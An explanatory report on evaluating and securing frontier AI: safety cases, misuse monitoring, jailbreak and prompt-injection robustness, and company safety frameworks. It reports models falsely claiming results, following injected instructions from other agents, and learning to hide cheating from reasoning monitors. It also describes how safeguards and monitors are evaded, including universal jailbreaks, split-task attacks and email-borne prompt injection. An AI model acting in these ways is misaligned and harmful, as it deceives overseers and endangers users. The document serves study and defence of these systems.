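Suppose a developer wants to release a model for customer service and claims that the release will not noticeably increase the risk of someone taking over a well-defended company network. It argues that the model is unable to take over such a network, and offers as evidence 60 failed attempts on a simulated one. This argument holds only if the simulated network was no harder to attack than a real one and the testers got as much out of the model as an attacker would. To support these two assumptions, the developer offers a comparison of the simulated network with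 real ones by independent security engineers, and a second round of failed attempts with ten times the token budget.

A critic can now challenge specific parts of the argument. The model failed all 60 attempts, but that leaves an upper bound of 5% on its success rate, and a determined attacker can try more than 60 times. The comparison with real networks may have left out companies with poor security. A human expert working with the model might succeed where the model alone fails. The developer can answer these objections with more tests, or narrow the claim. The main benefit of a safety case seems to be that it makes developers state the assumptions connecting a test to a decision, which are otherwise easy to leave out.

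AISI has published a template for this sort of argument from inability. A developer could have made the argument for GPT-5.6 Sol by pointing out that it failed every attempt at Zero Energy, though it also solved 14% of easy tasks on real software, which would have counted against any broad claim. For Astra, a developer can no longer argue from inability and would have to make the harder argument that the safeguards are strong enough. AISI has also published an example of that argument.

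In September 2026 OpenAI said that safety cases should come before further frontier training runs. This standard is harder to meet than requiring a case before release, because nobody can test a model that does not exist yet. The developer would have to predict the new model's abilities from those of earlier ones, and argue that its computers and staff could contain the model if the prediction was wrong. Zero Energy gives some idea of how wrong such a prediction could be. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, and GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it completed.

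## What can monitoring catch while a system is in use?

Monitoring can catch problems that test designers didn't think of, because it covers what people and AI agents actually do with a system. But the harm may already have begun by then, so monitoring helps only if someone notices quickly and acts.

### What developers watch

The obvious things to watch are what users type and what the model answers. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) lists several tools for this, including classifiers and hash-matching. Classifiers are programs trained to recognise a type of content, such as threats. Hash-matching compares the digital fingerprint of an uploaded file with those of known illegal images, so it can't recognise an image that nobody has catalogued.

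Many harmful projects look innocent when each message is read alone, so developers also monitor whole conversations and accounts. One question about how a company's login page works is unremarkable, but thousands of such questions about thirty companies in a single night would be worth investigating.

Developers can monitor an agent's actions as well as its words. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes software that looks for unusual behaviour while an agent runs, logs that record each step, and channels through which a person can approve an action or take over. If an attacker tricked an email agent into forwarding the payroll, the log would show that the agent opened the payroll file and attached it to a message to a stranger, even if everything it wrote sounded harmless.

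Developers can also read the reasoning that many models write out before they answer or act. This reasoning can reveal things that a model's actions don't, such as GPT-6 Astra's suspicion that the approval it had received was automated.

### From a flag to a response

At OpenAI, automated systems flag a conversation or account, and trained staff then review it in context. They can dismiss the flag, ban the user or pass the case on for a deeper investigation. OpenAI notifies the police if it finds an imminent and credible risk of harm to others. Users can appeal against a ban.

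Each of these steps can fail separately, as a Canadian case shows. In June 2025 OpenAI's software flagged a ChatGPT user who had described scenes of gun violence. About a dozen employees discussed telling the police, but management decided against it, according to The Decoder. Months later the user became the prime suspect in a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. In a letter to Canada's AI minister, OpenAI vice president O'Leary (2026) wrote that reviewers had banned the account but had not found the "credible and imminent planning" that OpenAI then required for a referral. OpenAI discovered the user's second account only after the suspect's name became public.

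OpenAI's software and reviewers both caught the first account, but the rule for involving the police and the check for returning banned users failed. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would now refer the account to the police under its revised criteria, which no longer depend on the user discussing a target, means and time. The German broadcaster DW reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, later apologised for not alerting the police. A looser rule will catch more people who mean to act, but it will also send the police to more people who were writing fiction or venting.

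### Scores and thresholds

The same trade-off exists at the first step. Anomaly detection gives each account a score for how unusual its behaviour is and flags the account if the score exceeds a threshold. A simple score is

z = (x − μ) / σ

Here x might be the number of requests an account sends in an hour, μ the average for similar accounts, and σ the standard deviation, which measures how much those accounts vary. If similar accounts average 40 requests with a standard deviation of 10, an account that sends 80 has a score of 4.

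Suppose that ordinary accounts' scores follow a bell curve centred on 0, and attackers' scores follow an equally wide curve centred on 4.

| Threshold | Attackers missed | False alarms per million ordinary accounts |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.3% | 22,750 |
| 3 | 16% | 1,350 |
| 4 | 50% | 32 |

Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error only by increasing the other. To reduce both, the developer needs a score that separates the two groups better, perhaps by combining the number of requests with the tools the account uses. Real scores also don't follow neat bell curves. A company testing its own security may look exactly like an attacker, and a patient attacker can spread the work over many accounts so that each one looks average.

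### Why most alarms are false

Harmful use is rare compared with ordinary use, so most of a detector's flags can be wrong even if it rarely misjudges a conversation. Suppose 100 out of ten million conversations are harmful, and a detector catches 95% of those and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others. It would produce 95 correct flags and about 10,000 false ones, so fewer than 1% of its flags would be correct.

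The general formula, where b is the share of conversations that are harmful (the base rate), r the share of harmful ones the detector catches and f the share of harmless ones it wrongly flags, is

share of flags that are right = rb / (rb + f(1 − b))

Catching more of the harmful conversations would barely raise the share of flags that are correct. Even if the detector caught all 100, that share would be about 1%. If it instead wrongly flagged a tenth as many harmless conversations, the share would rise to almost 9%. Using the original detector only on accounts where one in a thousand conversations is harmful would help even more, since about half of its flags would then be correct.

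Another remedy is a second review. Suppose a slower, more capable model reads each flagged conversation in full, keeps the flag on 90% of the harmful ones and removes it from 98% of the harmless ones.

| | Harmful | Harmless | Share that are harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| All conversations | 100 | 9,999,900 | 0.001% |
| After the detector | 95 | about 10,000 | 0.9% |
| After the second stage | about 86 | about 200 | 30% |

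At five minutes each, human reviewers would need about 840 hours to read the detector's flags. The second stage cuts this to about 24 hours but misses another nine or ten harmful conversations.

These figures are invented, and the second stage's 98% is probably optimistic. It receives only the harmless conversations that the detector flagged, such as crime novels and security research, which are harder to judge than average. If it cleared only 80% of them, about 2,000 would remain and 4% of the surviving flags would be right. As with layers of safeguards, a second check adds most when it makes different mistakes from the first.

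Published enforcement figures don't show how often a real system is wrong. Anthropic (2026) reports that it banned 1.45 million accounts between July and December 2025, received 52,000 appeals and overturned 1,700 bans, or about 3% of appeals and 0.1% of bans. But some wrongly banned users may not appeal, and Anthropic itself decides the appeals. The ban total also includes accounts that broke other rules, such as using the service from an unsupported country, so it is not a count of dangerous users.

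Changes over time are also hard to interpret. According to Anthropic (2025), the company sent 613 pieces of content to the American clearing house for child sexual abuse material in the first half of 2025. It sent 5,005 in the second half. Abuse may have increased, but Anthropic's description of its methods also changed, from hash-matching for known images to hash-matching and classifiers, so the company may have been detecting more of the abuse that occurred.

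### What companies have found

AI companies publish threat reports about people they have caught misusing their models. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the best-known case. In September 2025 Anthropic detected a group using its programming agent, Claude Code, to break into computer networks. Anthropic calls the group GTG-1002 and believes the Chinese state sponsored it. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies, and got into a handful of them. Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps.

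The attackers persuaded the model to help by claiming to work for legitimate security firms. Their software split the attack into small technical tasks that each looked legitimate on its own. Monitoring the pattern of sustained activity eventually exposed the attack, which judging single requests had failed to do. By then the group had broken into some of its targets. Anthropic then spent ten days mapping the operation, banning accounts as it found them and notifying victims.

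Outsiders could check little of this. BleepingComputer's *Anthropic claims of Claude AI-automated cyberattacks met with doubt* (2025) says that some researchers called the report "made up" and others thought it overstated. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, complained that the report included no indicators of compromise, the technical traces other organisations need to search their own networks for the same intruder. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, replied that the company had shared them privately, according to CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*. Jen Easterly, a former head of the American government's cybersecurity agency, credited Anthropic for disclosing the attack, but pointed out that outsiders didn't know how often people had to intervene or which tasks ordinary tools could have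 done as well.

Klein acknowledged that people had to build the framework that directed the AI, which he called the hardest part, and that they reviewed its output between steps. He also said the model sometimes falsely reported obtaining working passwords. He still thought the operation would have needed a team of about ten people without AI. As evidence of a link to China, he cited overlaps with earlier Chinese operations, the choice of targets, and activity that kept to office hours, with weekends off. He withheld some of the other evidence.

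Anthropic would have little reason to invent a story about its own product helping spies, and its logs are good evidence of what the model did. The 80% to 90% figure and the attribution to China are less certain, because they depend on Anthropic's interpretation of records that the public can't examine.

Some later reports are easier to check. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Its first case is a Russian espionage group whose AI agents checked whether security products had detected its malware and, if so, rebuilt it. This time Anthropic included indicators of compromise, and Microsoft had already published its own account of one of the group's methods in July. Anthropic also found that the approach it first saw in GTG-1002 had spread to every class of attacker it investigated, including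 lone individuals.

The speed of attacks is a growing problem for monitoring. In one case in the September report, criminals went from a stolen access token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. A reviewer who reads the alert the next morning can help the victim recover but can't prevent the theft. Monitoring also failed to prevent the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face in July 2026. In another case, attackers used a company's stolen key to an AI service for about three weeks, so their requests would have appeared to come from a legitimate customer.

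Google can see more of an attack than most AI developers because it also investigates break-ins at other companies. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) combines evidence from those investigations with activity on Google's own model, Gemini. In May 2026 Google announced its first identified case of an attacker with a zero-day exploit (an attack on a flaw unknown to the software's maker) that Google believes was developed with AI's help. Evidence from victims can expose an attack whichever model the attacker used, although AI's involvement is then harder to prove.

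OpenAI's reports deal largely with fraud and propaganda, and propaganda leaves public traces. Help Net Security's *Fraudsters integrate ChatGPT into global scam campaigns* (2026) describes one operation in which OpenAI found posts on X that matched comments a ChatGPT account had generated. In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed an Iranian operation that had placed nearly 100 articles in real news outlets under the names of invented journalists, and a Russian one that ran a fake think-tank in Latin America. According to CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation*, the Russian operators used ChatGPT to write internal reports on their successes. OpenAI could not corroborate all of these claims, and some may be false, since the operators had also asked its models to find events they could take credit for, whether or not they had been involved.

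Threat reports can't show how common misuse is, because they cover selected cases and leave out attackers whom nobody caught. Anthropic states that its September cases "aren't typical misuse", since it chose the most notable ones. In June 2026 it published a broader study of 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity over a year, but it chose only accounts with enough detail to analyse.

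### Incident databases

Incident databases are meant to cover every company's systems, and they rely mainly on the press. People submit reports to the AI Incident Database, which groups reports of the same event under one numbered incident. The entry for GTG-1002, for example, has 34 reports. By late July 2026, software had sorted 988 of the database's incidents by type of harm, using the MIT categories.

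| Type of harm | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious actors and misuse | 283 | 29% |
| Failures and limitations of AI systems | 261 | 26% |
| Discrimination and toxic content | 219 | 22% |
| Misinformation | 109 | 11% |
| Privacy and security | 76 | 8% |
| The two remaining categories | 40 | 4% |

Of the 283 misuse incidents, 193 are fraud, scams or targeted manipulation, and 84 are disinformation, surveillance or influence campaigns. That leaves only six for cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm, if each incident has one label. The breakdown probably omits many recent cases, since GTG-1002 is incident number 1263. Still, six is far fewer than the 832 accounts that one company banned for malicious cyber activity in a year. Cyberattacks may be reported less often than fraud because companies that lose data have reasons to keep quiet, while fraud victims may talk to journalists.

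The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that relies more on software. It scans news coverage and uses AI to summarize each event and explain why it counts as an incident or as a hazard, meaning something that could plausibly lead to harm. The OECD's *AI-Driven Cyberattacks Escalate, Lowering Barriers for Hackers* (2026) is a single entry that covers Anthropic's entire study of 832 accounts, so a count of entries would give all those accounts together the same weight as one faulty chatbot.

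Calculating a rate of harm requires knowing how many harmful events happened and how often people used the systems. A database built from press reports includes only the events that journalists covered, and it doesn't record how often the systems were used. If the press covers one AI fraud in ten this year and one in five next year, the count will double even if the amount of fraud stays the same. Databases can also repeat reporters' mistakes. CyberScoop opened its article on GTG-1002 by reporting that Anthropic claimed breaches of at least 30 organisations, but Anthropic had claimed about 30 targets and a handful of breaches. Legal duties to report incidents could make the counts more complete, but calculating a rate would still require data on use.

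The databases are much better as collections of examples. A hospital that plans to buy an AI system can look up how similar systems have failed, and one well-documented case is enough for that purpose.

### Where monitoring can't reach

Developers can't see how people use open-weight models that run outside their systems, and users of monitored models may do part of their work on other models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that attackers sometimes use different models at different stages. One Chinese influence operation combined ChatGPT with local models such as DeepSeek and Qwen, according to Infobae's *OpenAI revela los usos indebidos de ChatGPT* (2026). ChatGPT refused to help plan a campaign against Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, but the user later asked it to polish status reports on the same campaign. OpenAI learned of the operation from those reports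 and could have missed it if the user had used another model for them.

Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, told CyberScoop she found it odd that Chinese state hackers used a closely watched American model when they could have built something in-house. She suspected they wanted publicity. Whatever their motive, careful attackers have good reason to avoid monitored models, so threat reports probably overrepresent careless ones.

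Privacy limits monitoring even on a company's own service. In the example of ten million conversations, if people reviewed every flag, strangers would read about 10,000 innocent people's conversations to find 95 harmful ones. An automated second stage cuts the number of innocent conversations they read to about 200, which may be its greatest benefit. OpenAI restricts what its reviewers can see and makes them work within secure systems. Such limits are reasonable because people tell chatbots about their health and marriages, but seeing less makes it harder for reviewers to tell a novelist from someone planning an attack.

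Written reasoning has a different weakness, which is that it may not show what drives an action. A model generates its reasoning as text, just as it generates its answers, so it might act on something it never wrote down or write a respectable justification for an action that had another cause. Training can make this worse. If a developer penalises a model whenever its reasoning mentions cheating, the model may learn to keep cheating without mentioning it.

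If a model's written reasoning mentions misbehavior, that is useful evidence, but reasoning that mentions none does little to show that the model behaved well. OpenAI reported in 2026 that its newest model's reasoning was harder to monitor than that of earlier models. Developers who rely on written reasoning need to compare it with the log of what the agent did and investigate any mismatch.

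## How well do AI systems withstand deliberate attack?

Much of the research on deliberate attacks grew out of work on image classifiers, which sort pictures into categories. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) found that changes too small for people to notice could make a good classifier mislabel every picture tested. They called the altered pictures adversarial examples.

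They made one by searching for the smallest change that would make the classifier assign a particular wrong label. A computer can do this efficiently because it can calculate how a small change in each pixel would affect the classifier's output. They used this method to get AlexNet, one of the best classifiers of the time, to label a series of unrelated pictures "ostrich".

Random changes are far less effective than deliberate ones. Szegedy and colleagues added so much random noise to handwritten digits that people could hardly read them, yet classifiers still labeled 51% of them correctly. Adversarial changes about a sixteenth as large reduced that to zero. A classifier can therefore pass many random tests and still be easy to attack.

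Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued that neural networks are vulnerable to such attacks mainly because they behave much like simple weighted sums. Suppose an attacker slightly changes each of a picture's 150,000 colour values, always in the direction that raises the score of the wrong label. These small effects add up, whereas the effects of random changes mostly cancel out. If every value has the same weight, n coordinated changes have about √n times the effect of n random ones, which is nearly 400 times for this picture.

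Attackers don't always need a copy of the system they want to fool. Szegedy and colleagues experimented with six classifiers that recognize digits and found that between 2% and 87% of the examples made to fool one classifier also fooled another.

### Training against the worst case

The obvious defence is adversarial training, in which developers add adversarial examples with the correct labels to the training data. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) treats this as a contest between an attacker and a developer:

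min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here x is a picture, y is its correct label, and θ stands for the classifier's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The attacker adds a change δ from a set S of allowed changes. For example, S might contain every change that moves each colour value by at most 8 steps on a scale from 0 to 255. L is the loss, a number that is high when the classifier does badly, and E is the average over all pictures.

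The inner part of the formula (max) finds the most damaging allowed change to each picture. The outer part (min) then adjusts the parameters to minimize the average loss on the changed pictures. In practice, developers alternate between the two steps and only approximate the worst change.

Adversarial training protects only against the attacks used in training. *Optimization Problems for Machine Learning* (2019) notes that adding adversarial examples to the training data gives no guarantee against new kinds of attack.

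RobustBench, a public leaderboard, measures how well such defences work by running the same set of strong attacks on every classifier. In a copy from about 2024, reproduced by the security researcher Nicholas Carlini, the best classifier labelled 93.27% of unaltered pictures correctly, but only 71.07% when the attacks could alter them. The test used CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten categories that is one of the easiest tests in the field, and the developers had trained the classifier with 50 million extra synthetic images. Newer classifiers may do better, but after a decade of research an attacker could still spoil more than a fifth of the answers.

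### A guarantee for pictures

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) note in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* that stronger attacks later broke many defences that had seemed to work. They wanted a proof that no attack could change a classifier's label by altering the input less than a certain amount.

Their method makes many copies of a picture, adds different random noise to each, runs an ordinary classifier on all of them and takes the most common label. The noise is much larger than the attacker's change and drowns it out. The label is then certain to stay the same for any change smaller than

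R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise, pA the probability that a noisy copy gets the most common label, and pB the probability that it gets the runner-up. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle. R is a distance, which one finds by squaring the change to each colour value (on a scale from 0 to 1), adding up the squares and taking the square root.

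Suppose σ = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1. Then Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) about −1.28, so R = 0.25 × 2.56, or about 0.64. An attacker who made a change just under that size could alter one colour value by about 163 steps out of 255, or a thousand values by about 5 steps each, without changing the label.

The proof starts from the most easily fooled classifier among those that give 90% of the noisy copies the same label. Cohen and colleagues show that this classifier separates the two labels with a flat boundary at right angles to the attacker's change. If the attacker moves the picture a distance d towards that boundary, the share of copies with that label falls from 90% to Φ(1.28 − d/0.5), where Φ converts a position back into a probability. The share reaches 50% when d is 0.64, so the label keeps its majority at any shorter distance.

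More noise would increase R if pA stayed the same, but it also makes the picture harder to recognise. Cohen and colleagues measured this trade-off on ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 categories, using the best noise level for each radius.

| Radius R | Correct, with a guarantee up to R | Correct on unaltered pictures |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 57% |
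| 3.0 | 12% | 44% |

The guarantee also depends on sampling, because nobody can calculate pA exactly for a neural network. If all of 1,000 noisy copies get the same label, one can be 95% confident only that pA is at least 99.7%. With σ = 0.5, that limits the radius to about 1.37.

No comparable guarantee exists for open-ended language. The proof needs a fixed list of labels and a limit on how far the attacker can change the input. A chatbot can write any text, and deciding whether an answer is harmful takes judgement. An attacker can also completely reword a request without changing what it asks for, while adding the word "not" can reverse its meaning. The amount of wording that differs between two texts is therefore a poor guide to whether they should get the same response. One could try to certify a filter that only chooses between "allow" and "block" against changes to a few words, but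 attackers could change many more.

### Safeguards on language models

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to provide help its safeguards should prevent. A universal jailbreak works for a range of harmful requests, so it is much more useful to someone with a long project than one that works once.

OpenAI's refusal training includes a form of adversarial training in which an automated attacker called GPT-Red looks for weaknesses. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra, with its filters off, withstood jailbreaks better than earlier models. In one test, half the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used in training, which helps check whether the model has learned more than known tricks. However, OpenAI chose the prompts because they were designed to defeat its older models, so the comparison favors Astra.

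In another OpenAI test, the attackers change their approach in response to the model's answers, and the model passes only if it withstands every attempt. This is much harder than resisting most attempts. If the attempts are independent, a model that resists 99% of them has about a 37% chance of resisting 100 in a row.

Developers can also limit who can use a model. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to only about 40 organisations, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026), while OpenAI released GPT-5.5, which had similar hacking skills, to the public with strict guardrails. Access limits work even if the model can't tell a good request from a bad one. But they exclude many legitimate users and fail if someone steals an approved customer's key. OpenAI combines access limits with refusal training in Astra, which refuses more kinds of requests from users OpenAI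 has flagged as high-risk.

### How well filters work

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) introduced one of the best-documented sets of input and output filters. Anthropic used a "constitution", a written description of allowed and forbidden content, to generate artificial examples of both, then trained the filters on them.

In the main test of the prototype, 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours over two months attacking it for rewards of up to $15,000, according to the news site NeuronFeed. They had to find one attack that would get the model to answer all ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harms, and nobody did. The prototype also refused too many harmless requests, so Anthropic built a more practical version and tested it on artificial attacks. NeuralTrust, a company that sells AI security products, reports that 86% of jailbreaks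 succeeded without the filters and 4.4% with them.

The practical version raised computing costs by 23.7% and the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points. NeuronFeed reports that the increase in refusals, about 19 in a sample of 5,000 conversations, was not statistically significant. Anthropic also ran a bug bounty, which pays people for finding flaws, and participants found one universal jailbreak.

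*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), by Anthropic researchers, describes the successor. The new system first uses a linear probe, a very simple classifier that reads the model's internal activity while the model answers. The probe needs almost no extra computation because it reuses what the model has already computed. According to the United Nations University, the probe flags about 5.5% of exchanges, and only those go to a more computationally demanding filter that reads the question and answer together. The system then uses both scores to decide.

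| | 2025 filters | 2026 filters |
|---|---|---|
| Human red-teaming | Over 3,000 hours, on the prototype | Over 1,700 hours |
| Universal jailbreaks found | None in the prototype test, one in the bug bounty | None |
| Added computing cost | 23.7% | About 1% |
| Refusals | 0.38 percentage points added | 0.05% of real traffic |

The figure for the 2026 filters' added computation comes from NeuralTrust. The new system clearly uses less computation, but some of the improvements are smaller than they look. *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports a 40-fold reduction in computation, measured against a more demanding design from the same paper. OwnYourAI, a commercial site that reproduces the paper's main results, lists the new system as using 3.5% of the previous generation's computation, which is about a 29-fold reduction. It also lists the previous generation's refusal rate on real traffic as 0.073%,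 so by that measure wrongful refusals fell by about a third rather than seven-eighths. At a rate of 0.05%, the filters would still block 5,000 out of ten million requests.

The evidence of greater robustness is weaker. The red team found serious weaknesses at a rate of about 0.005 per thousand attempts, compared with 0.019 for the older filters. The new rate represents one discovery in roughly 198,000 attempts. The 95% interval for a rate based on one event extends to about five and a half times the estimate, so it includes the old rate.

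"No universal jailbreak" is also a narrower claim than it seems, because an attack counted only if it got answers to all eight target questions in as much detail as an undefended model would give. An attack that got good answers to five would not have counted, though five might be enough to cause harm.

### How long an expert needs

AISI measures safeguards by how long its experts take to find a universal jailbreak. In May 2024 it found leading chatbots highly vulnerable even to basic attacks, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Chatbots Highly Vulnerable to Jailbreaks, UK Researchers Find*. By December 2025, when it published its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, AISI had found universal jailbreaks for every system it had tested. The answers it extracted were nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards.

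Some systems had become much harder to break. AISI compared two models released six months apart, using requests for help with biological misuse. It broke the first in ten minutes with an attack that was already public. The second took over seven hours, and AISI had to invent a new attack. The UK government called the difference in time a roughly 40-fold improvement, which is correct for those two models but doesn't measure progress across the industry.

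In his talk *State of Jailbreaks* (2025), Xander Davies, the head of AISI's red team, described how much jailbreak times vary. One model took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse but ten minutes for other harmful requests. Recent models from different companies took from about 30 minutes to five hours. More capable models were barely more robust. In data from a public competition, capability explained only about 10% of the variation in robustness. Davies and his colleagues attribute progress in robustness mainly to the money and effort that companies put into safeguards.

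The latest figure comes from spring 2026, when AISI tested GPT-5.5's safeguards against hacking. The Decoder reports that the red team took six hours to develop a jailbreak that worked on every malicious request OpenAI supplied, including multi-step tasks in which the model acts as an agent. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented AISI from checking the final version, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

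| Test | Expert time to a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|
| Biological misuse, earlier model | 10 minutes |
| Biological misuse, model released six months later | Over 7 hours |
| Hacking, GPT-5.5, spring 2026 | 6 hours |

The six-hour and seven-hour figures concern different kinds of misuse, so they don't form a trend. If anything, six hours for hacking is encouraging, since AISI had usually found jailbreaks outside biology much faster. The figures also depend on who is attacking. OpenAI has given AISI unreleased versions of its safeguards, models with some guardrails removed and the written reasoning of its safety monitors. It also turned off some enforcement during testing. An ordinary attacker would have none of this help and might lose several accounts while trying.

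But an attacker may not need to create a new jailbreak. Once someone publishes one that took seven hours to create, the next person can copy it in minutes until the developer fixes the weakness. Software can also reduce the work of creating one. In February 2026, AISI introduced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Expert hours measure the effort needed to discover an attack, but the total harm also depends on how quickly the attack spreads and how quickly the developer responds.

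### Instructions planted in what agents read

The hidden text that told an email agent to forward the payroll is an example of prompt injection. Attackers can plant such instructions in any web page or document that an agent reads. A language model receives both its owner's instructions and the material it is working on as text, and it cannot reliably distinguish them. Qi and colleagues cite EchoLeak, a flaw in the office assistant Microsoft 365 Copilot. A specially written email could make Copilot expose confidential data without the user clicking on anything. Microsoft has since fixed the flaw.

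OpenAI's system card includes two tests of this kind of attack. In the company's own automated test, the share of attacks resisted rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, so the failure rate fell about 18-fold. The security company Gray Swan ran the other test, using 1,810 attacks selected from its public competitions. With up to 15 attempts per scenario, attackers succeeded 8.5% of the time against Astra, about a third of the 27.0% rate against GPT-5.6 Sol.

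The two tests count success differently, which could explain part of the gap. Another likely reason is that OpenAI tests its models with GPT-Red, the same automated approach it uses to train them, while Gray Swan's attacks come from outside the company. Gray Swan's test is probably the better guide to what a new attacker could do. An 8.5% success rate would be worrying for a company whose agent reads email from strangers, because an attacker can send 15 emails for almost nothing.

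Even the better figure could still allow a lot of harm at scale. If an agent resists 99.79% of planted instructions and meets 1,000 of them, there is about an 88% chance (1 − 0.9979¹⁰⁰⁰) that at least one succeeds.

Agents can also plant instructions for one another. OpenAI tested this with a simulated message board full of improper requests, such as to disclose private information. GPT-5.6 Sol followed the instructions 52% of the time, and Astra never did, although it interacted with the board in 27% of runs. OpenAI had repeatedly revised the test to provoke this behaviour, so the rates don't show how often it happens in ordinary use.

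It is safer to assume that some planted instructions will work and to limit the damage they can do. Qi and colleagues recommend giving an agent only the permissions it needs, running its tools in isolation and requiring approval for risky actions. An agent that can read the payroll but can't send files outside the company won't leak it by email, however persuasive the attacker's message is. However, an agent with few permissions can also do less useful work.

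### Safeguards that users can remove

Tamper resistance is a safeguard's ability to survive changes to the model's parameters, and it matters most for open-weight models. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* finds that removing these models' refusals takes few resources and only basic techniques. Developers also can't fix weaknesses in copies that other people already have. Davies said in a talk that open-weight models are about 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones.

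Refusal training is easy to undo because it changes a model's responses but leaves most of its knowledge in place. Filtering the training data is meant to avoid this problem. In October 2026 AISI reported that filtering the data for open-weight protein models, which are biological tools rather than chatbots, removed the targeted abilities with little harm to other abilities. But AISI also found that the protection would not necessarily survive fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of data. Someone who has the missing data may be able to train the model on it.

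That still makes misuse harder, since the person has to obtain the data and know how to use it. It helps less against a well-equipped laboratory than against a beginner, who would probably have trouble with both.

### Whether it is worth making attacks harder

AISI argues that safeguards are worthwhile even though they won't stop all misuse. Strong protection on the most capable models delays the point at which a dangerous ability becomes cheap and widely available. AISI calls this delay an "adaptation buffer", during which defenders can use the same ability to repair software or prepare hospitals. The buffer can be short. In 2026 AISI found that two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were about as good at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. If an open-weight model matches a closed model's skills but lacks effective protection, the closed model's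 safeguards can't delay access to those skills for much longer than this gap.

Making attacks slower and harder also deters some people and gives the developer more chances to notice an attack and ban the account. Many would-be attackers are not experts, and AISI expects that a novice would need far longer than seven hours to develop a similar jailbreak.

Davies' own experience supports the opposing view, that a determined attacker will still succeed. His team has become more sophisticated each time the defences have improved, and he thinks the field is "a long way from cracking it" against dedicated adversaries. A 40-fold increase only lengthens an attack from ten minutes to about seven hours, which would cost $700 if an expert charges $100 an hour. That might put off a teenager, but it would hardly matter to a government or to a criminal group that expects to make $50,000. Attackers can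 also choose the least protected model that is good enough for their purpose, so one company's strong safeguards may lead them to use a competitor's model.

Which view is more useful depends on the harm. Fraud involves many attackers seeking modest rewards, so a safeguard that stops most of them prevents most of the damage. With biological weapons, a single success could be catastrophic, so a low success rate is much less reassuring. Companies have reasonably put their strongest safeguards on biological weapons, but AISI's experts have broken those too. A developer that relies on safeguards in its safety case therefore has to argue that few attackers will succeed and explain what will limit the harm when one does.

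## How far can companies regulate themselves?

Under its own safety framework, a company judges for itself which abilities are dangerous and whether its safeguards are good enough.

### From threshold to decision

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three kinds of ability: biological and chemical work, hacking, and AI self-improvement, which means speeding up AI research itself. OpenAI tracks an ability only if it could plausibly lead to severe harm, meaning the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Each kind has two thresholds, "High" and "Critical". These are the ones for hacking:

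| Level | What the model can do | What OpenAI has to do |
|---|---|---|
| High | Automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automate finding and exploiting useful flaws | Secure the model against theft, add safeguards against misuse before release, and add safeguards against misalignment before large-scale use inside the company |
| Critical | Attack hardened systems in new ways, or exploit unknown flaws in many of them, with little or no human guidance | Halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard |

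OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group recommends which safeguards a model needs. The company's leaders can accept or reject the advice, and a board committee oversees their decisions.

In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in the unreleased GPT-6 Astra. It had reached that conclusion the night before. OpenAI paused only the Astra work that did not meet stricter security requirements, such as isolated test environments and restricted network access, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). The rule in the table calls for a halt to development at the Critical threshold, but OpenAI had not yet formally classified Astra as Critical.

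Later that month OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework. In November it gave a small group of vetted customers access to GPT-6 Cyber, a hacking model that it did rate Critical (CNA, *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*).

OpenAI itself decided how certain it had to be before the rule applied, what a Critical standard should require, and whether its model met that standard. Each of these steps may have been sensible. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an online critique of the 2025 version, argues that the framework "isn't much of a commitment" because it doesn't specify how sure the company must be that its safeguards work.

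Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has four thresholds, none of them for hacking. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, one covers AI systems with enough access and autonomy to commit serious sabotage, and one covers systems that could automate AI research.

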